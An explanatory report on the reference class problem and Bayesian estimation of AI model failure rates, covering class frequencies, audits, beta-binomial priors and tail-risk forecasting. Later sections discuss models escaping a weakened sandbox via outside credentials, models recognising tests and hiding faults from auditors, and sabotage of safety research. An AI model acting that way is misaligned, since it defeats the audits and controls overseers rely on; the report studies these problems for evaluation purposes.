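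In a similar case from Venn, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis, and an Englishman with tuberculosis has to decide whether to go. Venn thought the statistics left this completely open. In practice he would have given more weight to the tuberculosis, which probably affects the man's health more than his birthplace does, but that judgement comes from medical knowledge rather than the figures. Reichenbach's advice for such cases, as Thorn reports it, was to form no judgement and to collect more data on people who belong to both classes. An insurer can do that, but the developer of M can't build 50 more models before deciding whether to release this one.

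Venn also pointed out that an insurance company could safely use either set of figures as long as the mix of its customers stayed the same. This would fail once English customers with tuberculosis noticed which class paid less and all applied as members of that class. A developer who reports on her own model can likewise choose the class that suits her. She can truthfully describe M as a newest-generation model and report 5%, without mentioning her own record of 25%. Anyone relying on her estimate should therefore ask which other classes she considered. There is even more freedom to choose a class for an event with no close precedent, such as an AI takeover.

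### The same problem in other theories

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of this difficulty arise for all the main theories of probability, not only for those that define probability as frequency.

The classical theory defines a probability as the share of equally possible cases in which something happens. This share depends on how we divide the cases. If the cases are "faulty" and "sound", M has a probability of one half of being faulty. If they are "faulty because of its data", "faulty because of its code" and "sound", the probability is two thirds.

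The logical theory treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a claim. On this theory, "M is one of her models" and "M is a newest-generation model" may give different degrees of support to the claim that M is faulty. Using all the evidence avoids choosing between them, but the full evidence describes only M, so the probability has to come from a weighting of possible worlds. Carnap's family of weightings contains many to choose from.

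A propensity theorist has to decide which set-up has the tendency. It could be training any model of this generation, or training one at this company on this data with this random seed. These set-ups can have different propensities, and the propensity may move closer to 0 or 1 as the description fixes more of the conditions.

The most permissive form of subjectivism accepts any coherent credence, so it seems to avoid the reference class problem. Hájek called accounts of this kind "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide decisions. A stricter subjectivist can require credences to follow known frequencies, but must then choose which class's frequencies to use.

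Hájek divided the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of a fault in M really is. He answered that probability is always the probability of one thing given another. Textbooks usually define conditional probability from unconditional probabilities, but Hájek proposed taking it as basic. P(fault | her model) = 25% and P(fault | newest generation) = 5% can then both be true, much as a town can be north of one city and south of another.

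The epistemological part of the problem asks which of these probabilities should guide belief, and Hájek conceded that his proposal leaves it unsolved. The developer must decide whether to release M. If she conditions on both facts, she needs P(fault | her model and newest generation), the frequency in the overlap, which she could not measure. Hájek's proposal removes an apparent contradiction and shows which number is missing, but it leaves her with the same practical problem.

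An exchange about medical patients led to a similar conclusion. If 3% of a population will have a heart attack within ten years, doctors often treat the 3% as a physical tendency in each patient. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, objected that the risk varies from under 1% to over 50% across common groups of patients, so the average may fit few individuals. He compared the patient to a ball drawn from an urn. The 3% comes from the mix of balls in the urn, not from examining this ball, and is best understood as the doctor's credence.

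Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that calling the number a credence does not settle which frequency it should follow. The same patient may belong to several classes, such as people with diabetes, smokers and athletes. If she takes two drugs, her doctor may know what each does alone but not how they interact, and Devanesan thinks there is then no rational credence. That seems too strong for a doctor who has to prescribe something, and Devanesan accepts that anyone who must act needs a credence. Fuller had already granted that his account leaves part of the problem unsolved, since the credence still reflects a fact about the population.

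Devanesan sees more promise in causal models, which are meant to represent what produces the outcome. For M, such a model could be more useful than choosing any of the existing classes. If investigators traced the earlier faults to a data filter that the developer has since replaced, her 25% would lose most of its relevance.

### Estimating the overlap

Without causal knowledge, the two frequencies may still allow some estimate. Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed the cautious answer that the probability lies between the two frequencies, which for M means between 5% and 25%.

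Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argued that a single number is often available. His method applies direct inference to pairs. Suppose 25 of the 100 models the developer has built are faulty, and 5 of the 100 models in the newest generation are faulty.

1. Pair every model from the first class with every model from the second, which gives 10,000 pairs.
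2. Keep only the pairs whose members match, meaning that both are faulty or both are sound. There are 25 × 5 = 125 faulty pairs and 75 × 95 = 7,125 sound ones.
3. M belongs to both classes and necessarily matches itself, so the pair (M, M) is among those kept.
4. Of the 7,250 pairs kept, 125 are faulty, or 1.7%. By direct inference, that is the credence that M is faulty.

For class frequencies r₁ and r₂, the result is

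r₁r₂ / [r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)].

This is the formula from Wallmann and Williamson's rain example. Thorn justifies it with Reichenbach's own preference for narrower classes, since the matching pairs satisfy more conditions than the members of either original class. He doesn't assume that 1.7% of the models in the overlap are faulty, and the true share could be very different.

In Thorn's main example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. Suppose 60% of residents in south-facing apartments own a car, and 40% of residents on the third floor do. The formula gives a 50% probability that Robert owns a car, which seems fair because the evidence for and against is equally strong. If both frequencies are above 50%, the result is higher than either. Frequencies of 60% and 70% give about 78%, because Thorn treats them as two separate reasons to expect that Robert owns a car.

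A referee noticed that the same trick works with triples. With frequencies of 75% and 25%, pairs give 50%, but triples that use the second class twice give 25% and satisfy still more conditions. Thorn replied that requiring the two members from the second class to be identical narrows the triples again and brings back 50%. To prevent an endless series of such replies, he limits how many members a group may have. He admits that he knows of no compelling direct argument for this limit, but argues indirectly that without a limit, similar tricks would defeat every direct inference, including the simplest.

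The formula has a more practical weakness when faults are rare. It treats 50% as neutral, so a frequency of 25% always counts as evidence against a fault. But only 10% of all models are faulty, so a developer whose models are faulty 25% of the time has a worse record than average. Suppose M belonged to two classes with 25% fault rates. Either fact alone should worry the developer, but the formula combines them into a credence of 10%, the same as for a model she knew nothing about.

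John Pollock's earlier method also uses the overall frequency. The odds of a fault are 1 to 3 among the developer's models, 1 to 19 in the newest generation and 1 to 9 overall. Thorn's formula multiplies the first two, giving 1 to 57. Pollock's also divides that result by the overall odds, giving 9 to 57, or a probability of about 13.6%.

| Method | Class rates of 25% and 5% | Both class rates 25% |
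|---|---|---|
| Kyburg and Teng | Between 5% and 25% | 25% |
| Thorn | 1.7% | 10% |
| Pollock, with an overall rate of 10% | 13.6% | 50% |

Thorn objects that Pollock measures the overall frequency among all objects of any kind, which can lead to extreme results. If 1% of all objects have a property and two classes each have it at a rate of 50%, Pollock's formula gives 99% for the overlap. The formula is much more reasonable when the background class is all AI models, as in the table. It then agrees with Bayes' theorem if developer and generation are unrelated among faulty models and also among sound ones. This condition may not hold. If the developer's new methods interact with her data, the 13.6% could be far off.

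Thorn also objects that Pollock's method makes people almost certain of the actual frequency in the overlap, and he is right that this is too confident. It is better to treat the 13.6% as a rough credence about M.

Overall counts can sometimes settle a case. Roth and Tolbert quote a puzzle in which 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only 10 paid. Ten attendees were boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three were Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian boy scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if he is classed as an attendee, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian, and the puzzle is meant to show that there is no obvious way to choose among these classes. But 9 paying scouts and 2 paying Canadians make 11, and only 10 people paid. If the figures are exact, at least one person who paid was both a scout and a Canadian, so Alfred must have paid.

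The developer should not apply any of these formulas directly to the original audit counts. Because the rate for the newest generation is 0%, both Thorn's formula and Pollock's give exactly 0% for M, however bad the developer's own record is. That would be correct if no newest-generation model were ever faulty, but six sound models are too few to establish this. The developer first needs estimates that allow for small samples, for example from statistical methods that estimate each class's rate partly from data on related classes.

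### One forecast or thousands

Roth and Tolbert distinguish the "individual" reference class problem, which concerns a single forecast, from the problem "at scale", which concerns a statistical model that makes forecasts for a large population. A hospital might use such a model to predict which patients will need to return within 12 weeks. If each forecast depends on an arbitrary choice of class, two equally well-supported models could disagree about thousands of patients. Roth and Tolbert argue that such widespread disagreement cannot last, because it shows where to look for errors.

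Multicalibration starts with a calibration test like Dawid's, applied to one class at a time. A forecasting model passes for a class if its average forecast is within a stated tolerance, ε, of the actual frequency. The model is *multicalibrated* if it passes for every class in a chosen collection, and the classes may overlap. Whenever a model fails on a reasonably common class, its owner can use data to correct it, and each correction lowers its average squared error. That error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop.

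Suppose two models pass all the tests so far, but their probabilities differ by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of cases. The first model gives the higher probability in one group of these cases, and the second does in the rest. At least one of the two groups makes up at least ε/2 of the population. Within that group, the models' average forecasts differ by more than ε, so the actual frequency cannot be within ε/2 of both. At least one model therefore fails on this group, which the earlier tests did not include.

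For example, suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that a model in a large population of AI models is faulty, one using the record of its developer and the other the record of its generation. For 1,000 newest-generation models from developers with poor records, the first forecaster gives 25% and the second gives 5%. If 120 turn out to be faulty, both forecasts were wrong and should move towards 12%. This group is the overlap between classes that Reichenbach's rule could not handle, but 1,000 cases are enough to measure its frequency directly.

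Repeating the procedure produces, with any chosen level of confidence, two revised models that differ by at most ε on all but a fraction ε of cases, and neither has a larger squared error than before. Roth and Tolbert calculate what this takes for models with an initial squared error of at most 0.1. Leaving out constant factors, the models need about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points to agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. Recording more detail about each case does not increase the number of data points needed. Dawid's result about calibrated forecasters concerned an endless series of cases, so a guarantee for a finite number is an advance.

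It helps very little with only a handful of frontier models. With 20 data points, the same formula gives a tolerance of about 42 percentage points, so the two forecasters would have to agree within 42 points on only 58% of cases. Forecasts of 5% and 25% for M are already that close. The theorem also assumes that all the data come from one fixed population, but developers change their methods between generations. Even with enough data, M could be one of the few cases on which the forecasters still disagree, and Roth and Tolbert accept that the individual problem remains.

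Data on tasks are much easier to collect than data on models. A single deployed model may carry out millions of tasks, plenty to reconcile two forecasts of which tasks will go wrong. But if M carried out all those tasks, they add only one model to the class of its developer's newest-generation models.

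## Updating a class frequency with evidence about one system

The developer now sends M to the auditors. Her credence that M is faulty is 10%, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 9. The audit flags 80% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones, so the likelihood ratio for a flag is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If the auditors flag M, the odds become 16 to 9 and the probability of a fault rises to 64%. If M passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and the probability falls to about 2.3%.

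The same results come from counting. Among 1,000 models like M, the audit should produce roughly these numbers:

| | Flagged | Passed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 flagged models, 80 (64%) are faulty. Of the 875 that pass, 20 (2.3%) are faulty. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 10%, the same as before the audit. The developer therefore can't expect the audit to raise or lower her credence on average. If she is already sure that M will pass and that a pass will lower her credence that M is faulty, she should lower it now.

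Since a faulty model misbehaves on 1 task in 1,000, her credence that M will misbehave on its next task was 1 in 10,000. It rises to about 1 in 1,600 after a flag and falls to about 1 in 44,000 after a pass. A second pass would lower the probability of a fault further, to 0.5%, but only if the two audits err independently, and both will miss any fault that the auditors' questions don't cover.

### Ignoring the base rate

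The audit catches 80% of faulty models. This figure is P(flag given faulty), which people may confuse with P(faulty given flag), the probability that a flagged model is faulty. Starting from even odds is also a mistake, because it ignores what is known about models of this kind. The estimated probability of a fault would then be 94% after a flag and 17% after a pass, so the developer would overestimate the risk whichever result she got.

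How much the base rate matters is easiest to see by varying it while the audit stays the same:

| Base rate of the fault | Probability after a flag | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 84% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

When only 1% of models are faulty, most flags are false alarms, because the 5% of sound models that the test flags outnumber the 80% of faulty models that it flags. Psychologists have repeatedly given people similar numbers for problems such as cancer screening, and most people overestimate the probability that a positive result is correct when the base rate is low. Researchers still disagree about how much of this error comes from neglecting the base rate.

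The opposite mistake is to keep the 10% estimate after the audit because it rests on a real count. The count was the right starting point when the developer knew nothing else about M, but it would be unreasonable to ignore a flag that is 16 times as likely for a faulty model as for a sound one.

### From many plants to one plant

M is either faulty or sound, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Many systems differ by degree instead, so an analyst has to estimate a failure rate that could take any value. Kaplan and Garrick discussed an example from nuclear engineering, the problem of estimating how often the turbine at one power plant trips, or shuts down unexpectedly.

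An analyst studying a plant's turbine has three kinds of information: general knowledge of the turbine's design and manufacture and of the plant's operating procedures; the plant's own record, such as 3 trips in 5 years; and the records of similar turbines at similar plants. One method is to combine the general knowledge and the other plants' records into a single "generic" prior, then update it on the plant's own record.

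Kaplan and Garrick also described a newer, two-stage method:

1. Start with a prior based on general knowledge alone and update it on the records of the other plants. The result is a *population variability curve*, which describes how the trip rate differs from plant to plant.
2. Use that curve as the prior for the plant in question and update it on the plant's own record.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the curve from the first stage has only two values: 80% of plants trip 0.1 times a year on average, and 20% trip once a year. The mean rate is 0.28 a year. For a plant with rate φ, the probability of k trips in T years is

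(φT)ᵏ e^(−φT) / k!,

if trips occur independently at a constant rate. A plant with no trips in five years is almost certainly one of the better ones, and its estimated rate falls to about 0.10 a year. A plant with 3 trips in five years has a 74% probability of being one of the worse ones, and its estimated rate is 0.76 a year. That is higher than both the population mean and the plant's own record of 0.6 a year. It is still reasonable, because no plant in this population has a rate near 0.6, and 3 trips would be very surprising at one of the better plants.

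If the analyst had added up the trips and the years at all the plants, she would have found a single rate of about 0.28. With enough data she would have been very confident in that rate, even though no plant has it. The two-stage method avoids this by keeping the differences between plants in the prior. It needs records from a fair number of plants, because two or three are too few to estimate how widely the rates vary. The plant's own record should enter only at the second stage, or the analyst will count it twice.

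The same method can be applied to AI, with models in place of plants and test tasks in place of years of operation. Other models' results show how much failure rates vary, and tests of the model being assessed show where its rate probably falls in that range.

### The beta-binomial model

When each test ends in success or failure, there is a convenient formula for the second stage. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, derive it in a few lines. Let θ be the unknown failure rate. The prior is a *beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

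θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1).

Its mean is a / (a + b). The larger a + b is, the more tightly the curve clusters around that mean. If n independent tests produce y failures, the likelihood is proportional to θ^y (1 − θ)^(n−y). To update, multiply the prior by the likelihood, which adds the exponents:

θ^(a+y−1) (1 − θ)^(b+n−y−1).

This is another beta distribution, Beta(a + y, b + n − y). Its mean is the credence that the next test will fail:

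(a + y) / (a + b + n).

The mean can also be written as a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency:

The frequency of failure in a class of AI systems can serve as a starting estimate of the probability that one system in the class will fail on a given trial. Suppose a beta distribution with parameters a and b represents this estimate, with its mean, a / (a + b), set to the class frequency. If the system then fails in y of n trials, and the trials are independent with the same probability of failure, the updated estimate is [(a + b) / (a + b + n)] × [a / (a + b)] + [n / (a + b + n)] × [y / n]. This is a weighted average of the class frequency and the system's own failure rate. A larger a + b gives more weight to the class frequency, and a larger n gives more weight to the system's own record.

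The prior therefore counts for as much as a + b earlier tests, of which a were failures.

Suppose that the failure rates of similar models follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, with a mean of 10%, and that a new model has no failures in 90 tests. The updated distribution for the new model's failure rate is Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%. This mean is a weighted average of the prior mean of 10%, with a weight of 10/100, and the observed rate of 0%, with a weight of 90/100.

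The formula also applies to the share of faulty models in class R, which the report has so far taken to be 10%. Each audited model counts as one test. A developer with no idea of the share could start from the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If 2 of 20 audited models are faulty, her distribution becomes Beta(3, 19), which has a mean of 3/22, or 13.6%, and gives a 95% probability that the share lies between about 3% and 30%.

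Her credence that M is faulty should then be 13.6%, the mean of the curve. From there, a flag from the audit raises it to 72% instead of 64%, and a pass lowers it to 3.2% instead of 2.3%. These figures are higher because the uniform prior acts like one extra faulty model and one extra sound one. One extra fault is a lot to assume for a class where faults are probably uncommon. With only twenty models, the choice of prior still matters. If she had started from Beta(1, 9), the audits would have left her at exactly 10%.

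The two calculations use the same mathematics, but the beta curve in the first describes real variation in failure rates between models. In the second, it describes the developer's uncertainty about R's share of faulty models, which has a single actual value.

A prior helps most when a group is small. None of the 6 newest-generation models was faulty, and neither formula for overlapping classes gave a sensible result with a 0% rate. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, the estimate for the newest generation becomes 1/16, or 6.3%, and the estimate for the developer's own models falls from 25% to 2/14, or 14.3%. Pollock's formula then gives about 9% for M instead of zero. These figures are rough because the prior's 10% mean comes from the same 20 models. They also depend on the prior's strength. With Beta(10, 90), which has the same mean, the two group estimates would be 9.4% and 10.6%.

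A *hierarchical model* fits all the groups together and estimates the strength of the prior from the data. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) built a beta-binomial version for comparing models across tasks. The method pulls a model's extreme scores on tasks with few questions towards that model's scores on other tasks.

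Their simulation also shows how much a strong prior can affect a comparison between models. Two models, A and B, answered questions on three tasks. B was better, but only on the first task, which had just 200 questions. A standard resampling method could not distinguish the models. The Bayesian method correctly favoured B, but its prior was worth about 4,000 questions for each model and already assumed that B would get 52.5% right and A only 50%. If A's prior had been used for both models, the estimated difference would have been about 0.1 percentage points, too small to favour either model, instead of 1.3.

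### When no failure has occurred

Safety tests often end with no failures at all. The observed rate is then 0%, but the true rate could still be well above zero. The *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 90 tests without a failure, the limit is about 3.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would pass all 90 tests less than 5% of the time.

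The Beta(1, 9) calculation gave a mean of 1% for the same 90 tests. This is compatible with the 3% figure, because the posterior curve still has 5% of its probability above a rate of about 3%. A developer should use 1% as her best estimate for the next test, and report 3% if she wants a figure that the true rate probably doesn't exceed.

The rule of three doesn't use the base rate, so it can't replace an update. Suppose a faulty model fails on 1 in 1,000 tasks. By the rule, about 3,000 clean tasks are enough to rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. If a model completes 3,000 tasks without misbehaving and 10% of models in its class are faulty, the probability that it is faulty falls to about 0.6%. If 90% are faulty, the probability falls only to about 31%.

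The relevant sample size depends on whether the estimate is for one model or for a class of models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that looked for sabotage of safety research by four frontier models working as coding assistants in an AI lab. The tests found no confirmed cases. A large number of clean runs can put a low upper limit on each model's rate of sabotage in those tests, but the sample contains only four models. The rule of three is inaccurate for so small a sample, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper limit of 53% on the share of frontier models that would sabotage research in tests like these.

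Kaplan and Garrick applied the same reasoning to accidents that nobody had thought of. Analysts would have added any such accident to their list if it had happened, so none has happened at any plant. This is evidence, but the estimated frequency can depend heavily on the prior, and general knowledge is little help in choosing a prior for something nobody has imagined.

### Are successive models exchangeable?

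These updates assume that cases are exchangeable, so only the number of failures matters, not their order. The beta curve is one possible prior over the unknown long-run frequency in de Finetti's theorem.

Exchangeable cases can still provide evidence about one another. With a Beta(1, 9) prior over the share of faulty models, the first model has a 10% probability of being faulty. If it turns out to be faulty, the probability that the second is faulty rises to 2/11, or about 18%.

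Successive AI models may well violate exchangeability. Developers change their methods and try to remove faults they found in earlier models, and new abilities can bring new faults. The order of the models would then matter, and last month's model would be better evidence than one from two years ago. Models from the same company may also share data and training methods, so their faults could be more closely related than those of two models chosen at random.

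The audits of the 20 models can't settle whether the models are all exchangeable. If they were, there would still be a 48% chance that both faulty models were among the 14 older ones. The reasons to doubt that they are exchangeable come mainly from knowing how companies build models.

Some recent tests at the AI company Anthropic produced much larger differences. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping. The models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox at these rates:

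| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The mean rate for Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is 15.1%, which isn't close to the rate for any of them. It is less than half the rate for Mythos 5 and nearly five times the rate for each of the others. The rates also come from a test designed to tempt the models, so they don't show how often the same behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

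The class hardly matters for the five models in the table, because each has its own long record, but it does matter for the next model, which has no record. The mean of all five rates is 14.3%, and a beta distribution with the same mean and spread has an a + b of about 4. The earlier results therefore count about as much as four tests of the new model, even though they come from roughly 9,000 runs, assuming each model faced every scenario.

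Suppose the new model never leaves the sandbox in its first 100 scenarios. The two-stage estimate of its rate is about 0.5%. An analyst who pooled all 9,000 earlier runs, as though one model had produced them, would still estimate 14.1%.

Even the four-test prior treats the five models as exchangeable, which is doubtful. The rate in the Mythos line fell from 39% to 21% to 3.1%. Three exchangeable versions would come in this order one time in six, so the numbers alone are weak evidence of a trend. But Anthropic had good reason to reduce this behaviour, so a forecaster could sensibly give more weight to the latest version.

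An analyst also has to decide what counts as a separate model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Counting them as two members of the class would count one training process twice.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence, though without a formula. It argues from the company's experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones, then considers how Anthropic trained the current models and how they did in its alignment assessment. The report acknowledges that a model's relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, the earlier models would be a poor guide.

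### When a model recognises the test

The audit figures for M rest on the assumption that faulty models behave the same whether or not auditors are watching. A model that can recognise an audit might hide its fault until the audit ends.

Let r be the probability that a faulty model does this. When it hides the fault, it passes as often as a sound model, 95% of the time. Otherwise it passes 20% of the time, as before. So

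P(pass given faulty) = 0.95r + 0.20(1 − r).

| r | P(pass given faulty) | Credence in a fault after a pass | Credence after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 6.3% | 49% |
| 96% | 92% | 9.7% | 15% |
| 100% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

As r increases, both likelihood ratios move towards 1, so the audit provides less evidence. When r is 96%, a pass lowers the developer's credence only from 10% to 9.7%.

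The 96% comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not measure how often a faulty model hides its fault, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, and a sound model can be suspicious too. The 96% row is therefore close to a worst case, in which a faulty model hides its fault every time it suspects a test.

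It also matters how often a model suspects a test during real use. A model that hid its fault whenever it suspected a test, and suspected one almost everywhere, would also behave well most of the time after release. The dangerous model is one that can tell tests from real use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that frontier models can already do this very reliably, and that some reason about how to respond strategically.

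Mythos 5.2 had the lowest rate of the five models in the sandbox results, but Help Net Security also reports that it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Its low rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and attempts to interpret the model's internal workings.

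Base rates that come from audits have the same problem. The example avoids it by assuming that later investigation confirmed which of the 20 models were faulty. Without that investigation, the auditors would have to estimate the base rate from the share of models flagged. With the original audit, this share ranges from 5% if no models are faulty to 80% if all are, so it is a useful measure. With r at 96%, it ranges only from 5% to 8%, so an audit of 20 models would provide almost no information about how common the fault is.

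The research organisation Redwood Research similarly argues that if models often know they are being audited and can strategically conceal misalignment, we shouldn't expect audits to catch it. It suggests measuring the abilities a model would need to evade detection and using the results to decide how far to trust an audit. In the example, these measurements would put an upper limit on r, since a model that can't recognise tests can't hide its fault in response to them. However, a model might also hide these abilities. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have deeper access, including to models' internal workings, so they can look for awareness of tests that a model doesn't express in its written reasoning.

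### Forecasting from the training data

The training data are another source of evidence, and a model can't alter them by behaving well in an audit. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict misbehaviour from fine-tuning data before the training took place. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and narrowly flawed data can sometimes make the model misbehave much more broadly.

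Each of the more than 5,000 questions combined one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster had to give the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset would increase that failure.

To measure whether each failure increased, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, with 20 attempts at each question. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after fine-tuning on harmless data. They developed the forecaster on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the 5 strongest, using different datasets. The failure increased in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22%.

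The best forecaster combined four numbers in a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several inputs into a probability. The first was a base rate, how often the failure mode had increased in earlier fine-tuning runs. Two more came from language models that inspected the dataset and scored how coherently it pushed towards that failure and how strongly it pushed towards misbehaviour of any kind. The last was how often the model had shown the failure before fine-tuning.

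Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts by the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased would get a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Forecaster | All test cases | Within one failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate alone | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Base rate and the model's earlier failure rate | 0.736 | 0.700 |
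| All four numbers | 0.797 | 0.792 |

The base rate alone scored higher than any frontier language model that Chen and colleagues simply asked for a forecast, the best of which scored 0.653. But the base rate gives every dataset the same probability of causing a given failure, such as deception, so it can't help a developer choose between two datasets and scores exactly 0.5 within a failure mode. Telling datasets apart within a failure mode required evidence about the datasets themselves. The base rate was still needed across all cases, where the other three numbers scored only 0.655 without it.

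A model can rank cases well and still give poor probabilities. When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to the language model GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it to combine them, it ranked the cases nearly as well as the regression did, scoring 0.785. But its average squared error was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression and about 0.174 for answering 25% every time, which is roughly the frequency in the training cases.

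These results are some evidence that class frequencies can carry over from weaker models to stronger ones, at least for this kind of fine-tuning. But the five test models were weaker than the frontier models of the time, and each dataset had only 1,000 examples. The answers also came from multiple-choice tests. Models may behave differently in open conversation, and a more capable model might recognise that it is being tested.

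The forecaster is least informative about individual models. Three of its four numbers do not depend on which model is trained, so two models trained on the same data get very similar forecasts. Yet in the training cases, differences between models accounted for up to 19% of the variation in outcomes, and the particular combination of model and dataset accounted for up to another 40%, though some of that was noise. Chen and colleagues describe their method as mainly a measure of how hazardous a dataset is, and say the clearest way to improve it is to get a better signal from the model itself.

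## From one failure rate to many tasks, copies and years

Suppose M passes its audit. Its developer now has a 2.3% credence that M is faulty, and a credence of about 1 in 44,000 that it will misbehave on its next task. But her customers will give M thousands of tasks, and she wants to know how many failures to expect and how likely M is to fail at least once.

Both answers are easy to calculate when the failure rate is known. If each of n independent tasks fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is np, and the probability of at least one failure is

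1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. The two quantities are almost equal while np is far below 1, but then they separate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output. On average it produces one harmful output a day. The probability of at least one on a given day is only 63%, because some days have none and others have several.

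Even a small failure rate matters when a model answers many queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* points out that developers may test a model on thousands of examples and then release it to answer billions of queries a day. If the model fails once in a million queries, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures a day, but a test of 3,000 queries would have a 99.7% chance of finding none. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about events that developers never see during testing.

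### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Real queries vary in risk. Most may have almost no chance of producing a harmful answer, while a few have a substantial one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses a small test to forecast how high that chance will be for the riskiest queries in a much larger deployment.

They start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the probability that one randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. A single attempt would almost certainly look safe, but the probability still shows how close the model is to failing. The forecast then takes four steps:

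1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries. The score that one query in n exceeds is Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a, and the matching elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

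Here is an invented example. A developer tests 1,000 queries, so the ten highest scores cover the range from the riskiest 1% to the riskiest 0.1%. She finds that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and that one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The line then gives these values:

| One query in | has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
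| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.22% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

The straight line means that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the elicitation probability shrinks by the same fraction, here a third.

The highest elicitation probability among the queries in a deployment is the *worst-query risk*, and the table shows roughly what to expect. The same line also gives the share of queries above any chosen threshold, which Jones and colleagues call the *behaviour frequency*. The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one bad output when the model answers each of n queries once:

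1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk for n queries is estimated by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random, using the measured values for ordinary queries and the forecast line for rarer ones. In the invented example, the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries is about 12%, even though the worst query probably has an elicitation probability of only a few per cent. If the developer had sampled one answer to each of her 1,000 test queries, she would have had about a 0.13% chance of seeing a failure.

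The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail that is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues give only a loose argument for expecting that type, by analogy with the way a language model's prediction error falls during training. The method therefore has to be judged mainly by how well it works in practice.

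### How accurate the forecasts were

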